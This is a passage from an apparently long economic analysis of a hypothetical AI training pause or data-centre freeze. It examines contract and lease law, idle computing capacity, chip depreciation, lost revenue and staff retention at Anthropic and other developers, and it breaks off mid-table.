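Johnston surveyed the 2020 cases and concluded that courts almost never excused rent unless an express clause allowed it. He thinks they were right, because the value of a long-term contract lies in its certainty, and a party that wants a way out can bargain for one and pay for it in the price. Other legal scholars had argued for much broader relief, but few judges agreed.

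Judges sometimes read a general clause broadly. In 2022 a federal appeals court released the auction house Phillips from a promise to auction a painting because the pandemic and the closure orders were beyond its reasonable control, even though the clause listed neither. Johnston considers the decision a mistake. Even if it was right, the decision would be of limited help to a developer, because Phillips had promised to hold an auction, whereas the developer has promised to pay.

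A developer could reasonably object that store leases are a poor guide to cloud contracts. Traynor notes that many courts have treated a tenant as a property's temporary owner, who takes on an owner's risks. A buyer of computing services owns nothing. But courts have been almost as strict outside property law. According to Johnston, they refused to excuse parties hit by supply disruptions after the Suez crisis of 1956 or by the loss of financing after the crash of 2008.

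Insurance would probably not cover the loss either. Standard business-interruption policies pay for lost income only if physical loss or damage caused it, and a pause would not damage the chips. According to a count Johnston cites, federal courts dismissed 715 of the 741 COVID-19 insurance claims they decided on the merits.

### Rent that is due come hell or high water

In a finance lease, a financier buys equipment from a supplier and rents it to the user. Under section 2A-407 of the Uniform Commercial Code, once a business user accepts the equipment, its promises can't be cancelled or excused unless the other side consents. Lawyers call a contract term with the same effect a "hell or high water" clause. Either the statute or such a clause would largely remove the frustration argument.

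Lenders have good reason to want this protection. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance one group of Google TPUs, which Anthropic agreed to lease for five years. That debt would have been much harder to sell if Anthropic could stop paying whenever a government ordered a halt to AI training.

The statute may not cover every chip lease, because it excludes lessors that make or supply the equipment themselves. An Anthropic subsidiary owes some of its chip rent directly to Broadcom, according to Rijo. The two companies may still have written the same promise into their lease, as parties to large equipment leases often do.

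Under a finance lease, Anthropic would still owe rent on chips it had accepted before the pause. For chips still on order, the irrevocable promise would not yet have taken effect, and Anthropic would have only its ordinary contract defenses.

### What the filings show

According to Mint, Anthropic can cancel its Amazon contract only if Amazon materially breaches it, so a government order against training would not let Anthropic cancel. A contract that forbids cancellation can still contain a force majeure clause that temporarily suspends payments or lowers the minimum.

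The exhibits to Anthropic's October filing do not show whether the Amazon contract has one. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits includes a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no contract for cloud services. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. A securities rule lets companies omit terms they treat as confidential and consider immaterial.

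CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is public, with some terms removed, and so is its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta. Their terms on payment and government orders would override the default rules. The cancellation terms of OpenAI's much larger contract with Oracle are not public, so it is unknown whether a pause would release OpenAI from it.

### When a site is late

Even in New York, the law excuses a party from a contractual duty that the government has forbidden it to perform. A builder that missed a deadline because of a broad freeze would have a good defense against a claim for damages. But the customer would not have to pay for a data center it had not received, and might be able to cancel the contract.

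Some computing contracts let customers leave if a facility is late, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion agreement with Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines. Nscale had 25,000 advanced chips operating in August 2026 and plans nearly 500,000, so most of its capacity would still be unbuilt if a broad freeze began.

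Much would depend on whether a government order extended the deadline. If the force majeure clause covered delivery dates, the customer would have to wait, though contracts often set a final date after which it can leave anyway. Financing deadlines could be harder to extend. If a freeze deterred Nscale's lenders, the company's immediate problem would be a lack of money. Courts rarely accept that as an excuse, and the Hitz lease expressly ruled it out.

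Builders have had to pay for extra time even without a freeze. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner, is building a Texas site to serve Anthropic through Fluidstack. When it negotiated a later delivery date, it agreed to cover the first $359 million of cost overruns, Hindustan Times reported, and the changes required about $750 million of additional equity. After a broad freeze, a customer with idle machines could demand much more for waiting, or leave. A customer that lacked enough capacity to serve its users would have more reason to wait.

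Builders whose projects were delayed would still owe their lenders, because the rule against excusing money payments applies to them too. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, has not completed any data centers. It needs $174 billion to meet its commitments under contracts that could bring in $430 billion, largely from OpenAI.

### Where the loss would stay

A pause on research agents would leave every machine usable, so the developer would have almost no case for frustration of contract and would bear the whole loss.

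Under a training pause, the loss would also stay with the developer, except under contracts that expressly excused payment after a government order, and perhaps for machines that the developer could use only for training. Suppliers and lenders would share the loss if the developer ran out of money, or if they chose to reduce its bills to keep it as a customer.

Under a broad freeze, the developer would also go on paying for data centers already in use. Most of the loss on unfinished sites would fall on builders and their lenders, who would receive no rent until the freeze ended and might lose the tenant. The developer would go without the capacity it had ordered and probably could not collect damages from a builder the government had stopped. Any of these companies might seek compensation from the government, but filing a claim would not postpone the payments they owed private creditors.

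## How much capacity would stand idle, and how fast would it lose value?

Anthropic spends about two thirds of its computing budget on research, training and its own use of its models, so a training pause could idle more than half of its machines. The loss would depend on how many of those machines could be put to other uses and how quickly the rest lost value.

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The company's filing attributes $2.38 billion of that to serving paying customers but does not break down the rest. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude accounted for up to $640 million more, leaving at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but this exceeds the whole computing bill and probably includes other research expenses.

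Spending gives only a rough estimate of how many machines a pause would idle. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost among uses. Epoch AI points out that research also keeps chips less busy than final training runs do, because researchers wait between experiments, debug code and lose time to failed jobs. Some of the capacity that a pause would idle is therefore already idle for part of the day.

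OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A year earlier, research and training took about $4 billion of its $5.8 billion in computing spending, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports. Anthropic has moved the other way, with paying customers accounting for up to 44% of its computing bill in the first half of 2025 and up to 27% a year later. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their machines between their AI laboratories and their other businesses, so outsiders can't give a useful split for either company.

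Anthropic's computing bill rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If two thirds of that still went to research, training and internal use, a six-month training pause could idle about $13 billion of capacity before the company found other uses for it. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If research took the same share as in 2025, about half, six months of OpenAI's research computing would cost about $12.5 billion.

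### What each kind of pause would idle

The 66% is close to the most that a training pause would idle at Anthropic, because employees would still use Claude for ordinary work and safety research might go on. The idle share would also depend on what the order banned. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. An order that banned only final runs would leave most research machines busy, at least until researchers ran out of experiments worth doing without a new model to follow. An order that also banned the experiments would idle most of those machines.

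The share of capacity that a pause on research agents would affect is unknown and changing quickly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But the chips that run these agents already do inference, the same kind of work as serving customers, so a developer could switch them to customer use with little adjustment. Little capacity would need to stand idle, although some might do less valuable work.

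A broad freeze would idle the same research machines as a training pause, but they would be easier to reuse because customer demand would keep growing while no new data centers opened. The machines that had stopped training would be the only spare capacity.

### Moving machines to customers

Anthropic has more customer demand than it can serve, so it also buys short-term capacity, which typically costs more per unit. In a training pause, it could move customers onto its own research machines and let the short-term deals lapse, saving money even without new sales. The savings would be delayed if some of those deals run for several months.

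Beyond that, Anthropic would have to sell more. Paid and free use together account for about 34% of its computing spending, so moving every research machine to serving would nearly triple the capacity available to customers. The cost of serving paying customers rose about 2.3-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, serving would need about 50% more capacity after six months, or 18 of the 66 percentage points now spent on research. Demand might grow faster once the shortage eased.

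Anthropic could also cut prices. It took in nearly seven dollars for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, and it would owe rent on the idle machines anyway. But existing customers would get the lower price too, so if Anthropic halved its prices, usage would have to double just to keep revenue level.

Other companies might want the idle machines. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is confident that "plenty of other people want all our compute" if AI works overall (quoted in Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Other users would be harder to find during a mandatory pause, because every developer would be looking for them at the same time.

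Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If two thirds of their share went to research, a worldwide training pause would free less than a third of the total. That would increase the capacity available for other work by up to half. Global capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so an increase of half would equal about five months of growth. The estimate is rough, and the leading developers' share has probably risen since.

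Extra supply has already pushed down the price of renting AI chips. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, fell from a peak of $8 an hour to about $3 as more than 300 new providers entered the market. It also cites an index that fell much less, by 23% between September 2024 and June 2025.

Demand looks stronger now. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is growing much faster than supply. An analyst at the research firm DIGITIMES expects that if safety worries slow training, the machines used for it will move to inference, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵* (2026). He was considering a temporary, voluntary slowdown, which would free fewer machines than a mandatory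 pause for all developers.

Some training clusters would be poorly suited to serving customers. Their builders pay for very fast links so that tens of thousands of chips can work on one job, but answering a customer's request (inference) takes far fewer chips. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may be left with dedicated infrastructure that does not suit its needs. The problem is probably cost more than feasibility. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, assumes that operators normally train models on new chips and later switch them to inference. A pause would make that switch happen earlier.

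### Safety research as another use

During a pause, a regulator could let developers use otherwise idle machines for safety research, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. He asks whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

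His answer depends on whether the research machines can serve customers as soon as the developer has finished its most advanced model. If they can, finishing early is valuable, and it is usually cheaper to take computing for safety work from customers than from capability research. If they cannot, slowing the research has little effect on customers. But when research uses as large a share of computing as it does at Anthropic, capability research is the cheaper source either way.

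Gan studies slower research, not a complete stop. A training pause would go further and free the machines whether or not anyone wanted them for safety work, so using them for it would cost little beyond electricity and salaries. Gan also finds that safety work is worth more when it is done early, because the knowledge reduces every later danger, which is a reason to start as soon as the machines are free.

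Safety research would not bring in the revenue to cover the machines' rent, however, and the regulator would have to check that it was not capability research labelled as safety. Gan notes that the two are hard to tell apart and that genuine safety work can advance capability. The number of people who could make good use of the machines is also limited.

The table combines these uses for a six-month training pause at Anthropic. The starting share for safety research, 5% of computing, is Gan's assumption. The 20% is illustrative, suggested by OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment research 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years.

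| Share of Anthropic's computing after six months | Percent |
|---|---|
| Research, training and internal use before the pause | 66 |
| Safety research that continues | −5 |
| Growth in serving customers | −18 |
| Idle | 43 |
| Extra safety research, up to a 20% share | −15 |
| Idle with the extra safety research | 28 |

These figures treat Anthropic's stock of machines as fixed. Under a training pause, suppliers would keep delivering new ones, which would raise the idle share. Pent-up demand and employees' ordinary use of Claude would lower it. In the first weeks, before customers had time to respond, the idle share could be close to 60%.

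### Why an unused chip loses value

Leaving an accelerator idle does very little to prolong its working life, because age usually ends that life before wear does. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, examined replacement records from an American academic computing center. The center replaced six of more than a thousand cards, an annual rate of 0.36% for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82% for the newer H100. Google and Microsoft retired older Nvidia chips that still worked from their clouds after seven to nine years.

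A chip loses value because newer ones compete with it. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. The average chip shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than three months earlier.

Newer chips also do more work per watt, which matters because a data center has a fixed supply of electricity. If a new chip does three times as much work as an old one on the same power, and power is scarce, the owner could earn much more by replacing the old chip. As new chips enter the market, the price of a given amount of computing also tends to fall, so the old chip earns less each hour. A chip left idle for six months hardly wears, but it still faces more competition from the newer chips that entered the market in that time.

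### Three years or six?

Large technology companies spread the cost of their servers over about six years in their accounts. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry think this is too long, and some put the useful life at about three years. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) shows that the same $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its assumed life is four years, but only $5,000 if it is eight. Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

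In January 2025, Meta lengthened the life it assumes for most servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. The change cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to the annual report that Feeley cites. He notes that Amazon shortened its assumed life instead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has an obvious interest in persuading buyers that its chips last, and he claims that software updates have extended their life from about four years to eight or more, as the Russian site iXBT reported in *Nvidia* (2026).

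Both sides could be partly right, because a chip can run for eight years and still earn most of its money in the first three. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the electricity costs about 13 cents an hour at typical American industrial prices. An owner would therefore keep running the chip even if its rent fell by 90%. But that would not prove that the chip still earned enough to justify depreciating it over six years, which is close to Rajgopal's point about old chips that still work.

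The cost of a pause depends as much on when chips earn their money as on how long they last. Zeoli argues that chips earn much more when new than the even yearly depreciation charges in company accounts suggest. Suppose a chip loses 35% of its remaining value each year. Six idle months would then cost the owner of a new chip about 19% of its purchase price, but the owner of a four-year-old chip only about 3.5%. Developers tend to train on their newest machines, so a training pause would idle the chips that lose the most value.

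Prices in 2026 support the longer estimates of chips' useful lives. H100 rents rose 35% between January and October, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for every chip the firm tracked were 9% to 143% higher than if they had declined evenly over six years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that some customers have renewed H100 contracts at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier, with a few renewals running through 2028. Zuckerberg said an H100 was worth more than it had been a year before, but he gave no resale price, and his company owns a great many of them.

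Over a longer period, the oldest chips have lost rental value. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud companies post. The median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the oldest group's fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes from month to month, which may account for some of the movement.

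The high rents of 2026 may be due to a shortage at least as much as to the chips' durability. A training pause would ease the shortage by freeing machines used for research, and rents could fall toward the levels critics expect. The six-year life looks reasonable while demand exceeds supply, but an owner planning for a pause would be wise to assume a shorter one.

A pause in new models could also help older chips keep their value. The investor Tunguz argues that older chips lose value when new models need new kinds of hardware. He observed that the gap in hourly rent between Nvidia's B200 and the older H200 had shrunk to $0.28 in November 2025, then widened to $1.80 after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The timing fits his argument, but other changes in demand could explain the wider gap.

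Chip makers would still release better accelerators during a training pause, and customers would still want them for cheaper inference. A broad freeze would do more to protect the value of old chips, because owners could not add capacity for the new ones. That protection would end when the freeze lifted and the new chips arrived all at once.

### A one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical American data center with one gigawatt of servers costs $38 billion up front. In an earlier estimate, it attributed $14 billion of such a site's cost to everything except computing hardware. That leaves about $24 billion for servers and networking.

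(Zuckerberg gave a much lower figure of roughly $15 billion a gigawatt. Feeley treats it as the cost of the whole site, but it is so close to Epoch's $14 billion that Zuckerberg was probably leaving out the chips.)

The $24 billion of hardware would lose $667 million of value a month if it depreciated evenly over three years, or $333 million a month over six. The example excludes the building and power equipment, which would add only about $58 million a month if they lasted 20 years.

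Switching everything off would save about $49 million a month in electricity. That figure uses the assumptions in Epoch AI's model of such a site, which are a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and another 14% for cooling and other overhead. The saving would be smaller if the machines stayed on standby or the power contract had a minimum charge. Electricity is a small part of what the site costs, and saving it would not reduce depreciation.

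Suppose the owner rents half the site to a new customer at a 30% discount. Epoch estimates that the whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including a return on the capital. If the normal rent just covers that, half the site would bring in $354 million a month at full rent and $248 million after the discount. The owner would pay about $25 million of that for electricity, leaving $223 million.

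| Per month | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost if the whole site is idle | $667 million | $333 million |
| Income from letting half of it, after electricity | $223 million | $223 million |
| Loss that remains | $444 million | $110 million |

If the owner rents out half the site, the remaining loss over six months is about $2.7 billion with a three-year life and $660 million with a six-year life. The market sets the rent, whatever life the owner assumes in its accounts, so the same rent recovers one third of the loss with a three-year life and two thirds with a six-year life.

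Actual rents could be much higher. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at May 2026 on-demand prices, which would be close to $2 billion for a gigawatt. An owner who rented out half of a gigawatt site at half that price would earn about $475 million a month after electricity, more than the whole site loses in value each month over a six-year life. But customers who commit for years pay less than on-demand prices, and a pause that emptied many sites at once would bring those prices down.

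The example also leaves out financing, staff and taxes. With all of these included, Epoch estimates that the site costs about $13 billion a year (roughly $1.1 billion a month) if the hardware lasts three years, and about $7 billion a year (roughly $580 million a month) if it lasts seven.

### Sites that have not opened

A broad freeze would also delay unfinished data centers, which would lose money by opening late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a new 100-megawatt American site worth about $10 billion over its life. In their model, a three-month delay costs $178 million, six months costs $353 million, and a year costs $543 million, or about 5.5% of the site's value. A one-year delay costs less than twice as much as a six-month delay because the model discounts cash flows by whole years.

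Losses at a delayed site are moderate because it still earns its revenue later. The chips lose no working life if the builder has not yet bought them, and builders usually take delivery near the end of construction. The main cost is that revenue arriving a year later is worth about 6% less, after inflation, in this model. By comparison, an open site running at full capacity would lose up to $2.4 billion of revenue if it stood idle for a year, at the same model's prices.

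A freeze could cost some sites much more than that. Chips already on order with fixed delivery dates could end up in a warehouse, losing value as fast as idle chips in a working data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also assume that a hyperscaler pays for the site from its own cash. A builder with loans would owe interest throughout the delay and might lose its financing.

The model delays a single site while the rest of the market carries on, but a freeze would stop every site. Rents could rise during the freeze and then drop when many delayed sites opened together and began to earn. The model also assumes that chips need replacing every four years and that each new generation earns about as much as the last. If a freeze slowed the arrival of better chips, the first generation at a delayed site could earn for longer, which would offset part of the loss.

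## How much revenue and how many staff would developers lose?

Developers could keep selling their existing models during a training pause, so most of the revenue at stake is future growth. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. Over the next four quarters, it would take in $68 billion if revenue stayed at that level, or about $195 billion if revenue kept growing 47% a quarter. *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (Galaxus, 2026) rounds the higher figure to $200 billion but forecasts slower growth. A pause would immediately put the revenue above $68 billion in doubt, but it would threaten the $68 billion itself only if customers left or paid less as the models aged.

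### How quickly older models lose revenue

*Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an article in the newspaper Yeni Şafak about the company's prospectus, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Taken at face value, this means a developer with nothing new to release would soon have little to sell. But the figure is unconfirmed. The article does not name the quarter, and neither Tom's Hardware nor Mint mentions the figure in its account of the filing's numbers.

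The figure probably covers the second quarter, since the financial statements in the October filing ended on June 30, according to Rijo. If so, models more than six months old earned at most $2.3 billion, a fifth of that quarter's $11.56 billion. Anthropic's total revenue two quarters earlier was about $2.0 billion, based on the annual figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and the nine-month figure in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The older models may therefore have lost no revenue, and new models would have earned most of the revenue simply because sales had grown more than fivefold in six months.

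If the article meant the third quarter, older models earned at most $3.4 billion, compared with total revenue of $4.7 billion two quarters before. That would be a fall of roughly 28% in six months, or 15% a quarter. (Both comparisons are rough, because a model released partway through one quarter turns six months old partway through another.)

Even a 15% fall would overstate the danger to Anthropic. When a customer moves from an old Claude model to a new one, the old model loses revenue, but Anthropic keeps the customer. In a pause, there would be no new Claude to move to, so the danger would depend on how many customers left for another company, which the 80% figure does not measure.

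Falling prices are a more direct threat. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July, and that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data. Some of this decline came from better models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 did a task for about 40% less than Opus 5, through a lower price and improved efficiency together, and that the company had preserved its margins. A training pause would slow such efficiency gains, although engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

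Lower prices need not reduce revenue if customers use more. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told the newspaper that total AI spending would not shrink even after a 90% price cut, provided usage kept growing at its current pace. Usage might grow more slowly during a pause, because some of the growth comes from new models doing work that older ones could not.

Much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They trail the best closed models by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Şafak, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Vercel's customers seem to have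 moved cheap, high-volume work to open models and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered more. Vercel may not represent the whole market, and web developers can probably switch models more easily than banks can.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives a reason to expect that developers would lose large companies as customers more slowly. It argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that the difficulty of switching does not fade in the same way. Businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software and to meet compliance rules, so replacing it takes more work than choosing a different model from a menu.

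The third quarter of 2026 offers limited evidence of how falling behind affects a developer's revenue. Anthropic's growth dropped from 144% to 47%, though its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's new models while OpenAI and others did better, and he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, which could have slowed growth whatever customers thought of the models. Unlike a paused developer, it kept releasing models throughout the quarter.

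### One firm, one country or every developer

All of this evidence comes from a market in which rivals kept releasing models, so how well it applies to a pause depends on which other developers would also have to stop.

If a government paused only one firm, that firm's customers could switch to better models within months, and most have no long-term contract to stop them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its own precautions could leave it behind less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. thezvi reads the same document as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors, and he concludes that the company will not slow down on its own. A one-firm pause would force the paused firm to fall behind in the way Anthropic is trying to avoid, and the falling prices and quick turnover of 2026 would be a fair guide to the effects.

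A pause in the United States alone would protect American developers from one another but not from Moonshot and other foreign companies. If open-weight models kept improving at their recent pace, they would match the frozen American models after about four months and then pass them. Catching up could take longer, because rival laboratories have probably been training on Claude's answers and would gain less from a Claude that had stopped improving. Some American companies would refuse to use Chinese models at any price, but others could run them on their own machines without sending data abroad.

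If every developer had to stop, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and the open models would stay about four months behind. Current revenue would then be much safer than the 80% figure suggests. Developers would still compete on price, perhaps more fiercely, because they could all use their idle research machines to serve customers. Customers willing to accept a slightly weaker model could still leave for a cheaper one.

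A worldwide pause would also remove some customers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint says this is likely to include AI laboratories training models on Claude's responses. If those laboratories could not train models, they would have less reason to pay for Claude. At the third-quarter pace, that share of revenue is $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year, though some of these customers presumably use Claude for other purposes.

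### A year of revenue

The table starts from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and shows the following four quarters. The 15% fall comes from the less favorable reading of the 80% figure. The 10% and 20% growth rates are illustrative.

| Case | Change each quarter | Revenue over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic pauses | −15% | $46 billion |
| Only American developers pause | None at first, then −15% | $54 billion |
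| Every developer pauses, sales flat | None | $68 billion |
| Every developer pauses, sales still growing | +10% | $87 billion |
| No pause, slower growth | +20% | $109 billion |
| No pause, growth as in the third quarter | +47% | $195 billion |

Sales could grow during a worldwide pause because developers could use idle research machines to serve customers waiting for capacity. Under a broad freeze, that growth would stop once those machines were fully used.

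If Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have grown 20% a quarter for a year, a pause would cost it $41 billion if sales stayed flat and $63 billion if they fell. If revenue would have grown 47% a quarter, the losses would be $127 billion and $149 billion. The assumed growth without a pause affects the estimate more than the assumed decline during one, and it is harder to check, since growth had already fallen by two thirds from one quarter to the next. Someone could make a pause look expensive by choosing the last row of the table, or cheap by comparing flat sales with current sales.

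The loss would begin some time after the order took effect. Anthropic could keep winning customers with its newest model for a while, and an order that stopped only training might let it release a model it had already finished. The loss would continue after the order ended because the next model would still be late. Revenue from a late model is partly postponed and partly lost, depending on whether a rival releases a comparable model first.

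### What stops and what does not

A pause would also save money, but less than the research budget suggests. If research, training and internal use still took two thirds of Anthropic's computing spending, they would cost about $26 billion a year at the third-quarter pace.

Anthropic could stop paying only some of these costs. It could most easily drop the short-term capacity, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would save roughly $20 billion a year at most, less any purchases it had already committed to. Leaving the SpaceX deal would take longer, because Tom's Hardware reports that its initial periods run until January and March 2027.

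The remaining $6 billion or so of research computing falls under longer contracts, and those bills would keep growing as suppliers delivered new capacity.

Lower sales also bring lower selling costs. In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, going by margins Tom's Hardware calculated. If those costs moved in line with sales and Anthropic made the full $20 billion saving, flat revenue would still leave it about $14 billion worse off over the year than 20% quarterly growth would. Falling revenue would leave it $31 billion worse off. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 47%, flat revenue would leave it $83 billion worse off.

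These savings don't include pay. Anthropic could lay off researchers who had no models to train, but it would need them again when the order ended.

### How shares hold people in place

Anthropic pays its staff partly in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares that an employee earns by staying, usually over four years. At the end of June, it had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for RSUs and $3.1 billion for other share awards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). That averages about $5 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, but the filing does not show how the awards are distributed, so any one person's amount could be very different.

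Suppose an engineer joins with RSUs worth $4 million, vesting at $1 million a year for four years. If the share price doubles, the engineer earns $2 million a year in shares, and a rival has to beat that. If a pause halves the price instead, the grant is worth $500,000 a year, and a rival could double that by offering $1 million. The engineer also has less reason to expect the price to recover while the company cannot train new models.

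Anthropic's staff had become used to a rising share price. In April 2026 some of them sold shares at $25.91 in an offer that Anthropic arranged (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, 2026). In November the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of public trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anyone who had left in April would have given up any unvested shares before the price nearly quadrupled.

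Expected growth supports much of that price. During the autumn, some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after seeing its finances, even though revenue was still rising by 47% a quarter, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Slower growth was one reason. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reported that investors also worried about volatile markets and political opposition to data centers. A long training pause would presumably worry investors more than a slower quarter.

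A fall in the share price would affect some staff more than others. Early employees hold options to buy shares at an average of $2.89. If the price fell from $97 to $48.50, each option would lose about half its value but would still be worth $45.61. IBTimes UK reported that staff held options worth $98.2 billion at the end of June, of which $50.1 billion had vested. Staff have already earned the vested options, so these give them no reason to stay.

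A pause would most weaken the incentive to stay among recent hires. They have yet to receive most of their shares, and many of those shares came at higher prices than early employees paid. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so at least 3,300 of its 5,300 employees had been there for less than a year.

The timing of a pause would matter too. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading and can sell a further 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. The remaining restrictions last up to 180 days from the listing, according to The Tech Portal, or until about the middle of May 2027. If a pause began in the summer of 2027, many long-serving researchers would already have a lot of cash, and the company would find it hard to use money to keep them.

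These figures measure what staff would lose by leaving, but they don't show how many would leave. Even if few people resigned during the voluntary halts of 2026, more might leave during a long mandatory pause. The voluntary halts lasted weeks rather than a year, and Anthropic's staff had a special reason to stay because their RSUs depended on the listing as well as on time served. Anthropic approved more RSUs after June, according to NDTV Profit, but this isn't evidence of a retention problem, because a company hiring this fast needs large grants anyway. Better evidence would compare resignations before and after a halt, by job and by the value of each person's unvested shares.

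### Where they could go

Researchers' choice of other employers would depend on which other developers had to pause, just as customers' choice of suppliers would. If only one firm paused, its researchers could do the same work for a rival the following month. If only the United States paused, they would have to emigrate to keep training frontier models, and visas, families and possible limits on sharing what they know would keep many at home. If every country paused, no frontier laboratory could offer them the work they had lost, so their employer would not have to pay as much to keep them.

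Many staff would not need to leave. Developers would still need people to make the released models cheaper to run and to build products on them, and those products would be the main way to compete while nobody could release a better model. Such products can bring in substantial revenue. PitchBook put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and growing.

Other staff could move to safety research. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the people who built Anthropic's systems would have to turn further toward "double- and triple-checking" that they are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Researchers who train models already have many of the skills needed to test them, but some may lack judgment about what to check, and those who joined to build the most capable model in the world may not want to spend a year checking an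 existing one.

Start-ups would attract staff whose vested shares had made them rich enough to fund their own companies. These companies could use existing models or train ones too small for the order to cover. Google and Meta would also have an advantage in hiring. The pause would stop their frontier training too, but their share prices depend mainly on advertising, so the pay they offer would lose less value.

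A research-agent pause would have nearly the opposite effect. Mint reported that in September Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but if AI systems had to stop doing research, people would have to take over much of that work, and developers would compete harder for the few who could do it. Researchers would gain bargaining power, and their pay might rise even as their employers grew more slowly.

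### What it would cost to keep them

A developer could compensate staff for some of what they lost on their shares. Anthropic expects to record its $23.7 billion of RSU expense over an average of 2.1 years, which suggests that staff earn roughly $11 billion of shares a year, valued at the prices when Anthropic granted them. The table shows the annual cost of making up for a fall in the share price, either for all staff or for the quarter of staff the company most wanted to keep, assuming that they hold a quarter of the RSUs.

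| Who gets the extra pay | Shares fall 30% | Shares fall 50% |
|---|---|---|
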